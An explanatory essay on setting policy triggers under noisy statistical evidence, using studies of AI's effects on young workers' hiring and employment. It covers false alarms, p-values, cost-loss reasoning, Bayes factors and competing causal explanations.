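# Designing AI Policy Triggers Around Weak and Noisy Early Indicators

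## What a policy trigger is and how it can fail

A policy trigger is a rule, set in advance, that starts an action when an indicator crosses a threshold. The indicator is the quantity being measured, such as an unemployment rate or a model's score on a test. The threshold is the value at which the rule takes effect. The action is what a government or company must then do, such as pay a benefit or hold back a product. American agencies that manage federal land and wildlife use such rules, and *Decision-making triggers, adaptive management, and natural resources law and planning* defines them as "pre-negotiated commitments made by an agency" about what it will do depending on what monitoring shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related promise made by developers of advanced AI, the if-then commitment, which ties specific safeguards to predefined levels of capability.

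One reason to settle all this beforehand is that it takes time. A legislature that starts work after people have lost their jobs has to agree that something happened, draft a bill, find the money and set up a way to spend it. A trigger lets it do the slow part before anyone is waiting for help. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, similarly cautions that the pilots, grants and tax credits in bills now before Congress may not grow quickly enough if AI's effects arrive faster than those of earlier technologies.

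The other reason to set thresholds in advance is to limit argument. Once a signal arrives, everyone knows who will gain and who will lose, and they interpret it accordingly. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), preset thresholds fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict when, but disputes over whether a line has been crossed can still block action. The land agencies ran into this problem. *Decision making triggers in adaptive management* examined three plans, covering Columbia River salmon, oil and gas development, and a habitat under the Endangered Species Act. How enforceable the triggers were depended partly on how specifically the agencies had written them, and the parties also fought over who designed, interpreted and paid for the monitoring.

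The American jobs report for November 2026 shows how much the wording of a trigger matters. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected about 90,000 new ones, and revisions took another 78,000 off the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4 percent, and the economist Dean Baker pointed out in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that job growth over three months still averaged 47,000. A rule to act "when payrolls fall" would have fired on that report. A rule to act when unemployment rises would not have, nor would a rule to act when the three-month average of payroll growth turns negative.

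### False alarms and detection delay

If nothing had really changed in the labor market that November, the payroll rule would have produced a false alarm, firing without the change it exists to detect. The opposite failure is detection delay, the time between a real change and the trigger firing. GovAI describes the risk of each failure for AI and jobs, where overreaction could misallocate resources and too little preparation could leave workers without support.

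With the same data, a designer can reduce false alarms only by accepting later detection, and vice versa. Chance moves every reading up or down a little. If the designer raises the threshold until chance seldom reaches it, a real change must also grow larger or last longer to reach it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) illustrates this with a shift in the average of a noisy series. One threshold detects the shift 60 observations late, or two months if readings are daily. A lower threshold detects it much sooner but also gives a false alarm at observation 112, before the shift has occurred. More sophisticated rules, such as CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until their total passes a limit, involve the same tradeoff because someone must set the limit.

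### Reading a noisy number

The US unemployment rate is a convenient example for explaining the statistical terms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates it from a survey, contacting about 60,000 households a month. A different sample would give a slightly different rate, so the measured rate would change from month to month even if the true rate stayed the same, as the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* explains.

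The **standard error** is the typical size of that chance movement. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating standard errors and confidence intervals*, the survey has to be precise enough that a monthly change of about 0.2 percentage points is significant at the 90 percent level when unemployment is 6 percent. Chance results stay within 1.645 standard errors 90 percent of the time, so the standard error of the monthly change must be about 0.2 ÷ 1.645, or 0.12 points.

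A **confidence interval** is a range around the estimate, built from the standard error. If the Bureau could repeat the survey many times, about nine in ten of the 90 percent intervals it built this way would contain the true change. Suppose the measured rate rises by 0.1 points, and the 90 percent interval runs from a fall of 0.1 to a rise of 0.3. The interval includes zero, so the reading is compatible with no rise. People who want to dismiss a weak signal tend to leave out that the reading is equally compatible with a rise of 0.2.

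The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if nothing has really changed. It is about 0.41 for a measured movement of 0.1 points, 0.10 for 0.2 points, and 0.014 for 0.3 points. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05.

**Statistical power** is the probability that a test will find a real effect of a given size. If the true rate rises by exactly 0.2 points and the threshold is also 0.2 points, chance will push about half of possible readings below the threshold, so the power is only 50 percent. The table shows what happens if the designer moves the threshold, or if the Bureau instead surveys four times as many households, which halves the standard error.

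| Households surveyed | Threshold for the monthly rise | False alarm in a month with no change | Chance of catching a true 0.2-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.20 points | 5% | 50% |
| 60,000 | 0.24 points | 2.5% | 38% |
| 240,000 | 0.15 points | 0.7% | 79% |

The middle row is the usual 5 percent test, which splits its errors evenly between false rises and false falls, so the chance of a false alarm is 2.5 percent each month. If the monthly errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over twelve months would be about 26 percent. Only the larger survey improves both columns, and it costs money every month.

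So far this section has covered whether a number moved, but a trigger for AI's effects also has to address why it moved. The simplest tool for that is **difference-in-differences**, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. In a telephone survey of fast-food restaurants before and after the increase, average employment per restaurant rose by 0.59 full-time equivalents in New Jersey, from 20.44 to 21.03, and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania, from 23.33 to 21.17. The estimated effect is the difference between those changes, a gain of 2.75 full-time equivalents per restaurant. This assumes that employment in New Jersey's restaurants would have changed by the same amount as in Pennsylvania's if the minimum wage had not risen.

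That gain was narrowly significant at the 5 percent level. Then Neumark and Wascher, in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, repeated the comparison with payroll records from 230 restaurants and found a 4.6 percent fall in employment, also significant at that level. Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, defended their original survey with official payroll data, which showed similar or slightly faster growth in New Jersey. They traced the disagreement to a small set of restaurants belonging to a single franchisee. So two significant results had opposite signs because the teams had used different records. A standard error measures chance variation in sampling but doesn't cover a bad comparison group or an unusual batch of data, which may well be the larger danger for AI and employment.

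### When acting pays

Weather forecasters worked out long ago how to act on uncertain warnings. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, set out the standard version. Someone stands to lose an amount L if bad weather comes, and can avoid the loss by taking precautions at cost C. Let p be the probability of the bad weather. Doing nothing costs pL on average, and taking precautions costs C whatever happens. Precautions are therefore the cheaper course when

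pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio. Suppose a government can avert a 10 billion dollar loss with a measure that costs 1 billion. The ratio is 0.1, so the measure is worth taking if the probability of harm is above 10 percent. If the measure costs 6 billion, the probability has to exceed 60 percent. At a probability of 30 percent, the expected loss is 3 billion, so the same evidence justifies the first measure but not the second. L includes only the loss that the measure would avert, so a retraining program that prevents a quarter of a 40 billion dollar loss has an L of 10 billion.

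Comparing expected regrets gives the same threshold. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives it in a more general form for a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively. In money terms, an unneeded measure wastes C, and failing to take a needed one forfeits L − C. The two expected regrets are equal when (1 − p)C = p(L − C), which again gives p = C/L. For the 1 billion dollar measure, a false alarm wastes 1 billion and a miss forfeits 9 billion. A government that acts at exactly 10 percent will therefore break even despite being wrong nine times in ten, though many people would call such a trigger broken.

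That reaction does harm that the simple rule leaves out. Roulston and Smith (2004) modified the weather version so that people heed warnings less as false alarms accumulate, and found that the best threshold can then lie above C/L. Something similar probably holds for a policy trigger, since legislators can repeal one that keeps giving false alarms.

### Why 5 percent is not a threshold for action

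Statistical significance cannot replace estimates of cost and loss in deciding when to act. The cost-loss rule needs the probability of harm given the data, whereas a p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if chance alone were at work. In a review of the long dispute over p-values, the statistician Robert Matthews explains that the calculation assumes the result is a fluke, so it cannot also be used to determine whether that assumption is right (Matthews, 2026).

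Calculating how likely harm is after a significant result requires a prior probability, meaning how likely the harm was before the data came in. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) gives the formula. Suppose a test has a 5 percent false-positive rate and 80 percent power, and the prior probability of harm is 10 percent. Out of 1,000 situations, 100 involve real harm, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Harm is therefore real in 80 of the 125 flagged situations, or 64 percent, though other priors give very different answers.

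| Probability of harm beforehand | After a significant result | After a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

With a prior of 1 percent, a significant result justifies the 1 billion dollar measure but falls far short of justifying the 6 billion dollar one. With a prior of 50 percent, the 1 billion dollar measure is worth taking even after a non-significant result, because the remaining probability of 17 percent is still above the 10 percent threshold.

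The 5 percent level also ignores how much harm each kind of error does. Manski complains that researchers conventionally accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive and a 10 to 20 percent chance of a false negative, and that the theory of testing gives no reason for the asymmetry. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) repeats his example of a cancer that patients survive for an average of one year under the usual treatment. A new treatment might cut that to a third of a year or add four years. With the conventional test, the average loss is 0.05 × ⅔, or a thirtieth of a year, if the new treatment is worse, and 0.20 × 4, or four fifths of a year, if it is better. Swapping the two error rates would reduce the larger of the two losses to a fifth of a year.

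The case for keeping conventional standards is stronger than this arithmetic suggests. Ioannidis (2019), in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses*, argues that most studies leave their analysts enough room to produce whatever signal they want. A significance threshold at least forces investigators with a p-value of 0.09 to bend the analysis or add spin, whereas without one they can fit any result to the story they already believed. Priors leave similar room. Machete objects that nobody can compute them in practical situations. A ministry that wants to spend and an industry that wants to be left alone could easily choose quite different ones.

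A common standard also shapes behaviour before any data exist. According to *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), a well-chosen p-value threshold discourages companies with ineffective drugs from seeking approval, because the trial would cost them more than they could expect to gain. Courts rely on the shared vocabulary too. Kafadar (2021) cites a judge who criticised a plaintiff for claiming that a p-value of 0.15 "represents 85% certainty", which confuses the two probabilities.

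But these are mostly arguments for fixing the rule before the data arrive, and they give little support to the number 0.05. Ioannidis himself calls that level a weak and easily abused filter, and he wants analysts to build monetary and other considerations into their thresholds ahead of time. The *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, written to defend significance tests against calls to abolish them, likewise says that decision thresholds should take account of "the consequences of incorrect decisions". *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) applies this reasoning to drug approval. Rejecting an effective drug usually harms society more than approving a useless one, so the paper would allow up to about a quarter of approvals to be mistakes.

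A policy trigger can meet Ioannidis's demand if its designers publish the cost, the averted loss, the prior and the method of analysis before the first reading. They can still inflate the averted loss or skew the prior, but they have to do so before they know what the data will show. The published numbers will also need updating. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as imperfect but often necessary and calls for a way to update both the values and the metrics. Every update reopens the argument that the trigger was supposed to settle, so the rule also has to specify who may change it and when.

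## A barely significant fall in hiring of young workers

In March 2026, two economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026). They compared workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI with workers whose jobs are not, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Unemployment had not changed significantly, but people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in the exposed occupations about 14 percent less often than in 2022. The economists call this fall "just barely statistically significant".

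### How the study measures exposure

AI exposure usually means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do. Massenkoff and McCrory measure what they call observed exposure, which is based on the tasks people already use AI for. They start from O*NET, a database that lists the tasks of about 800 US occupations. Each task has a 2023 rating of 1 if a large language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. They then check whether the feasible tasks turn up often enough in work-related use of Claude, with data from August and November 2025. Tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely get full weight, and tasks it only helps with get half. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. If workers spend half their time on a task that Claude automates, 30 percent on one it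 helps with and the rest on things it doesn't do, their job scores 0.5 + 0.15, or 65 percent.

In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings cover 94 percent of tasks, but observed exposure, which adds the usage check, covers only 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers score zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards.

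Claude's users are not a cross-section of the workforce, which weakens Massenkoff and McCrory's measure. Computer and mathematical occupations produce 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but make up 3.4 percent of US employment, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026). As some validation of their measure, Massenkoff and McCrory had noted that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth for more exposed occupations. When Yin and Ogut rebuilt the measure and reweighted it to match the workforce, that relationship shrank by 45 percent. In a separate test on employment, switching from Claude's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign of the estimated effect.

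Massenkoff and McCrory tested their own judgment calls, such as how much more to count automation than assistance, and the ranking of occupations barely changed, but these tests don't establish who the users are. Yin and Ogut's tests concern employment levels and projections, so we don't know whether the 14 percent fall in hiring would still appear after the same reweighting. A government that used observed exposure in a trigger would need to freeze the list of exposed occupations. Otherwise a new product or a price cut at Anthropic could change who is in the group.

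### What the survey data showed

The data on workers come from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Massenkoff and McCrory used difference-in-differences to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who have no exposure. Just before ChatGPT's release, the exposed workers earned 47 percent more, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much further among the unexposed, who more often have to work in person. These differences make it harder to assume that the groups would have moved together after 2022 without AI, though their unemployment rates have followed similar paths since the pandemic.

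Unemployment among exposed workers rose slightly relative to other workers, but the economists could not distinguish the difference from zero. They still found no clear effect when they moved the cutoff for "exposed" anywhere from the median to the 95th percentile, looked only at young workers, or used unemployment insurance claims instead of the survey. They estimated that the study could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point or more. Unemployment in the exposed group was about 3 percent, so the study should detect a doubling, as in the Great Recession, but probably not a rise to 3.5 percent, which would add a sixth to the number of unemployed people in the group.

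The survey interviews the same people in consecutive months, so the study counted how many 22 to 25 year-olds reported a job that they had not had the month before. Job starts in unexposed occupations held steady at about 2 percent a month. Starts in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates diverged in 2024. The 14 percent fall is an average over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, including 2023, before the rates diverged.

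Workers over 25 showed no such fall. This may be because AI does the simpler work that employers used to give to beginners. But Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. Surveys also tend to record job changes less accurately than whether someone has a job. Job starts in exposed occupations fall by the same amount whether a graduate becomes a nurse instead of a programmer or finds no work at all, but only the graduate without work needs help.

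The original chart of this result also had the labels of the two groups reversed, so it showed young people's hiring holding steady in exposed occupations and falling in unexposed ones. Anthropic corrected the chart on March 8, three days after publication, according to the news site TechInformed.

McCrory returned to the subject in a July 2026 essay. Newer government data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but hiring of young people into exposed jobs had softened over the past year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*. Lichtenberg doesn't update the 14 percent figure. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), McCrory also suspects the cooling of the US labor market since 2022, the largest on record outside a recession. Both hiring and layoffs have been low, which affects people at the start of their careers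 first. Because job starts in unexposed occupations held steady, this cooling could fully explain the fall only if it hit exposed occupations harder, which is possible.

Both economists also worked on an October study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which found that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Anthropic has rebuilt its work around AI more thoroughly than almost any other employer, so this finding is little evidence for or against the national estimate.

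### What a p-value of 0.05 is worth

"Just barely" significant suggests a p-value slightly under 0.05. To convert that into a probability that hiring really fell, we need a prior and a Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if hiring really fell than if it didn't. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, derived a ceiling on the Bayes factor that a given p-value can support:

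largest Bayes factor = 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 0.05 the ceiling is 1 ÷ 0.407, or about 2.5. Suppose an official initially put the chance of a real fall at 20 percent. The prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplying by 2.5 raises them to at most about 0.6, a probability of 38 percent. Even after a significant result, this official should think it more likely than not that there was no real fall.

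A more generous calculation compares "no change" with a true fall of exactly 14 percent, the size that fits the data best. The estimate is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which makes it 6.8 times as likely under a 14 percent fall as under no change (e^(1.96²/2) = 6.8). This Bayes factor raises the probability of a fall from the prior of 20 percent to 63 percent.

The answers differ because the two alternative hypotheses specify the effect with different precision. The generous calculation assumes a fall of 14 percent, a size that nobody had predicted and that was taken from the data. The 2.5 ceiling allows for an effect of unknown size in either direction. This vaguer hypothesis also makes many other results likely, so the observed result supports it less. The table adds an intermediate case, in which someone predicted a fall but not its size, and the possible sizes follow half a bell curve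 of the most favourable width.

| Alternative to "no change" | Largest Bayes factor | A 20% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A change in either direction, size unknown | 2.5 | 38% |
| A fall, size unknown | 4.0 | 50% |
| A fall of exactly 14 percent | 6.8 | 63% |

These are all upper limits. Sellke and colleagues describe a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. Among results with a p-value near 0.05, at least 23 percent come from these useless drugs. The share is typically close to half, about what it was before the trials, and in that case the result is almost no evidence that a drug works.

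The numbers are also much lower than the earlier example of a test with 80 percent power would suggest. In that example, a significant result multiplied the odds by 16, which would raise a 20 percent prior to 80 percent. But that calculation covered all results with p-values below 0.05, including very strong ones. Sellke and colleagues call it "an egregious mistake" to treat a p-value of 0.049 as if it meant only "below 0.05".

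A prior of 20 percent may be too low, because an earlier study of payroll records from the company ADP had already reported falling employment in this age group. But Massenkoff and McCrory looked at five outcomes: overall unemployment, youth unemployment, insurance claims, and job starts for younger and for older workers. Testing several outcomes makes a chance finding more likely. If these were independent tests and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one significant result would be 23 percent. The outcomes overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, and the payroll study gave the researchers a good reason to look at young people's hiring in particular.

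The 20 percent prior already justified a measure with a cost-loss ratio of 10 percent, so for that measure it matters little how the result is read. A measure that needs a probability of 60 percent is justified only on the most generous reading. These are probabilities that hiring fell for any reason. An official who puts the probability of a real fall at 38 percent, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI would be the cause, should put the probability of a fall caused by AI at 19 percent.

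### Why the true fall is probably smaller

Even if hiring did fall, the 14 percent is likely to be an overestimate. When a study is noisy and the true effect is small, an estimate can reach significance only if chance has inflated it. Significant estimates are therefore too large on average, by a factor that *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls the exaggeration ratio.

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the true fall. If an estimated fall of 14 percent is barely significant, its standard error is about 7 percentage points (14 ÷ 1.96). With that standard error, an estimated fall smaller than 13.7 percent would not be statistically significant. If the true fall is 5 percent, any significant estimate of a fall is therefore at least 2.7 times the true size, and the average significant estimate is larger still.

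| True fall | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 17% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 30% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 82% | 22% | 1.1 |

Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed true effect should come from outside the study. In their main example, a survey found that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter, with a p-value of 0.015. Decades of birth records show that sex ratios rarely move by more than a point or two, so the 8-point estimate was almost certainly far too high.

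There is no evidence that solid for AI and hiring. The closest may be *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They found that the share of 20 to 24 year-olds employed in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, a relative decline of about 5.5 percent. But they count people who hold jobs, while Massenkoff and McCrory count people starting them, and both use the same survey. Their result therefore makes 5 percent plausible but does not establish it.

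The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results. Massenkoff and McCrory published their null result on unemployment, so they might well have published the hiring figure whatever it was. But a trigger that fires only on significant results would bring the problem back. If a government then used the estimate that fired the trigger to set the size of a hiring subsidy, it would on average plan for a 17 percent fall when the true fall was 5 percent. It would be better to use data collected afterwards, which would not have been selected for significance.

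### Unemployment or job starts

Massenkoff and McCrory prioritized unemployment because an unemployed person wants a job and doesn't have one. Fewer openings in one occupation may do no harm if a related occupation has more. This is a strong argument when the policy pays benefits to people out of work.

The Current Population Survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never becomes a programmer because of AI. If she once worked in a shop, the survey counts her as an unemployed shop worker. If she has never worked, it records no occupation for her, and if she gives up looking, it doesn't count her as unemployed. Atkinson and Yamco therefore chose not to sort the unemployed by AI exposure. They tracked people's movements into and out of jobs instead, and found that layoffs of young workers from exposed jobs had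 not risen. The fall in employment came mainly from fewer people moving straight from outside the labor force into those jobs.

A trigger based on the national unemployment rate would do no better. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if every missing job had meant one more unemployed person, the rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points in almost three years. The survey can barely detect a monthly change twice that size.

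Job starts do capture people who never enter these occupations, but they are noisy. If the survey reaches 5,000 people aged 22 to 25 in a given month and 2 percent of them start a job in the occupations of interest, that is about 100 people, and chance alone typically moves the count by 10 in either direction. A 14 percent fall is hard to distinguish from that noise. Combining months reduces the noise but adds delay. Atkinson and Yamco use twelve-month averages, so a sudden fall takes a year to appear in full. The noise in the baseline is permanent because the baseline is a single year, 2022, and nobody can go back and interview more people.

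Another option is to widen the definition of unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, added graduates aged 22 to 25 who say they want a job but are not searching, which raised the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points. Using data through August 2026, they found no significant increase in summer 2026 under either definition, whether they compared the graduates with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This is decent evidence against a large hidden pool of graduates who want work. It can't rule out the less visible outcomes that Massenkoff and McCrory list, because the sample excludes anyone enrolled in school, and a graduate who settles for a different job counts as employed.

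Unemployment by age, not broken down by occupation, does seem to show that young people are having a harder time. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed found that the employment rate of 18 to 24 year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, and CIO Dive reports that most of the drop came from unemployment rather than from people leaving the labor force. But the unemployment rate covers young people looking for every kind of work, so it doesn't indicate whether AI is responsible. Job starts by occupation provide some evidence, though the estimated fall is only twice its standard error.

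## A widening payroll gap whose cause is disputed

Payroll records cover far more people than a household survey, so chance variation matters less in them than it did for the 14 percent fall in job starts. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and since revised, uses records from ADP, a large US payroll processor. The three Stanford economists now estimate that employment of 22 to 25 year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses. They call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

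### How the economists calculate the gap

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people. The economists follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. For longer comparisons, they use firms with records going back to January 2018. They sort occupations into quintiles, from least to most exposed, using the same 2023 task ratings that Massenkoff and McCrory started from. About 30 percent of the sample has no job title, so where possible they fill in missing titles from the same worker's records in other months.

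Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. In November 2022 the exposed occupations employed about 57 of every 100 workers in this age group. They have since lost about 6, and the other occupations have gained about 4, so total employment in the age group fell by only about 2 percent. If 5 of the 100 had simply moved from exposed to less exposed occupations, nobody would have lost work and the gap would still be 18 percent. A government therefore can't tell from the gap how many young people need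 help. Young workers did fall behind older ones, though, since employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent among people aged 35 to 40.

The gap arose from differences in hiring, not from layoffs. Departures from jobs became less common in both exposed and unexposed occupations. This agrees with what Atkinson and Yamco found in the government's household survey.

### What happened to the first headline number

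The first version of the study reported a relative decline of 13 percent, and a revision with data through September 2025 raised it to 16 percent. Both figures came from a regression that compares exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of a firm cutting all its hiring equally in a bad year. In August 2026 the economists switched to the simpler comparison described above, which put the gap at 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier estimates of 13 and 16 percent.

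The economists had also improved how they match ADP's job codes to the exposure ratings and filled in missing occupations. These revisions hardly changed the simple gap but affected the firm-adjusted estimates more. An appendix applies the original sample rules to the new data and reports the results in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.

| Measure, ages 22 to 25 | Data through July 2025 | Data through June 2026 |
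|---|---|---|
| Firm-adjusted, most exposed fifth | −11.7 log points (p = 0.02) | −5.3 log points (p = 0.26) |
| Firm-adjusted, second most exposed fifth | −10.5 log points (p = 0.02) | −12.8 log points (p = 0.02) |
| Simple gap, two most exposed fifths | −15% | −19% |

Suppose Congress had responded to the first version with a law that subsidised the hiring of young workers for as long as the top row showed a fall of at least 10 log points with a p-value below 0.05. The subsidy would have begun on the 2025 estimate and stopped in August 2026, as the economists announced that the gap had widened to 19 percent. Better data processing alone can move the estimate, so the subsidy could have stopped without any recovery in hiring. It would have continued if the law had named the second most exposed fifth instead. A vaguer law, tied to "the decline found in the Stanford study", would have left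 an agency to choose between 5 percent and 19 percent, and employers might have challenged its choice in court.

To avoid this, the law could specify the formula, the sample and the computer code, and require an agency to run the old version alongside any new one for a year or two. The law would still depend on ADP, which owns the records and lets the economists use them under an agreement. The Stanford team publishes occupation-level results every month, so an agency could probably recompute the simple gap itself, but it would need the firms' records to recompute the firm-adjusted estimate.

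### Education as a rival cause or a channel

In a regression comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, the estimated difference in employment growth is −0.179, or about 18 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.036. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a million samples. The fall in job starts might have been due to chance, but this gap is almost certainly real, at least among ADP's firms. It is still unclear whether AI or something else caused it.

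The economists test some rival causes by comparing occupations that are similar in another way, such as how easily people can do the work from home. The 95 percent intervals here are calculated from the economists' standard errors.

| Characteristic held constant | Difference in growth (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
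| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Holding the college share constant halves the estimate, which is then no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The standard error also grows by about half, because exposed occupations tend to employ graduates and the data contain few cases that separate exposure from education. For example, no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35 percent. The loss of significance doesn't show that the effect is zero, since the confidence interval with this control still includes a fall of 18 points.

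Education is another possible explanation for the gap. People who turned 22 after 2021 did part of their schooling during the pandemic, and employers may have found them less prepared. Demand for graduates may also have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. In either case, employment would fall in occupations that employ many graduates, including those exposed to AI, and the smaller estimate would be more accurate.

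But controlling for education could also hide AI's effect. Language models are good at work that relies on written, standardised knowledge, which is what colleges teach. Suppose AI halved hiring in every job that depends on such knowledge, and employers required degrees for all those jobs. A comparison of occupations with the same share of college graduates would then find little difference in hiring, even though AI had caused the entire fall. In that case, the larger estimate, which doesn't control for education, would be the better one.

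Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, but a trigger either fires or doesn't. With a threshold of 10 points, only the first estimate would set it off, so whoever writes the rule has to take a position on the role education plays in the gap.

Comparing occupations by workers' education helps to separate the explanations. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, such as bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, employment of young workers still fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. A decline in the quality of college education can't easily account for that. Among occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, and exposure made much less difference. This looks more like a general problem for graduates, though AI could have caused that too.

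*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used three million course syllabi and data from LinkedIn profiles to study how quickly graduates found their first jobs. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks that language models can do found jobs slightly faster, which is the opposite of what should have happened if AI had made that knowledge worthless. The association is small, however, and students choose their own courses, so abler students may have picked the more technical ones.

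### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that rising interest rates explain the gap better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. They found that job postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38 percent of workers in those occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, sectors they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

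They also doubt that employers could have acted so quickly. In software and customer service, almost half of the decline in young workers' employment had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with privacy and security assurances for companies, came out that August. Even in late 2023, fewer than 6 percent of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

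Iscenko and Curto Millet's best argument concerns the narrow age band. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the 22-to-25 group by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would age out and no new 22-year-olds would join. The older groups would stay the same size, because people would age into them from below. A hiring freeze that treats all ages alike thus produces a large fall among young workers and none among experienced ones. The absence of a gap at older ages is therefore weaker evidence against a general slowdown than it looks. They add that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

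Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this objection. They find a similar divergence among 18 to 21 year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where workers start younger and the ageing effect should differ less between exposed and unexposed occupations. They also looked at the junior share of new hires, which ageing of the existing workforce does not directly affect. Between 2019 and 2025, that share fell by about 1 percentage point for each standard deviation of AI exposure. Lambert and Schindler ran the same regression on data from online career profiles and found that remote work accounted for the decline instead.

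Frank and colleagues also found the timing problem in unemployment insurance claims, which they used to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations from January 2015 to October 2025. The risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when the spread of AI should have pushed it higher. Without interest rates in the model, the additional rise after ChatGPT was large and highly significant, but it was no longer significant once they allowed the risk in exposed occupations to vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate.

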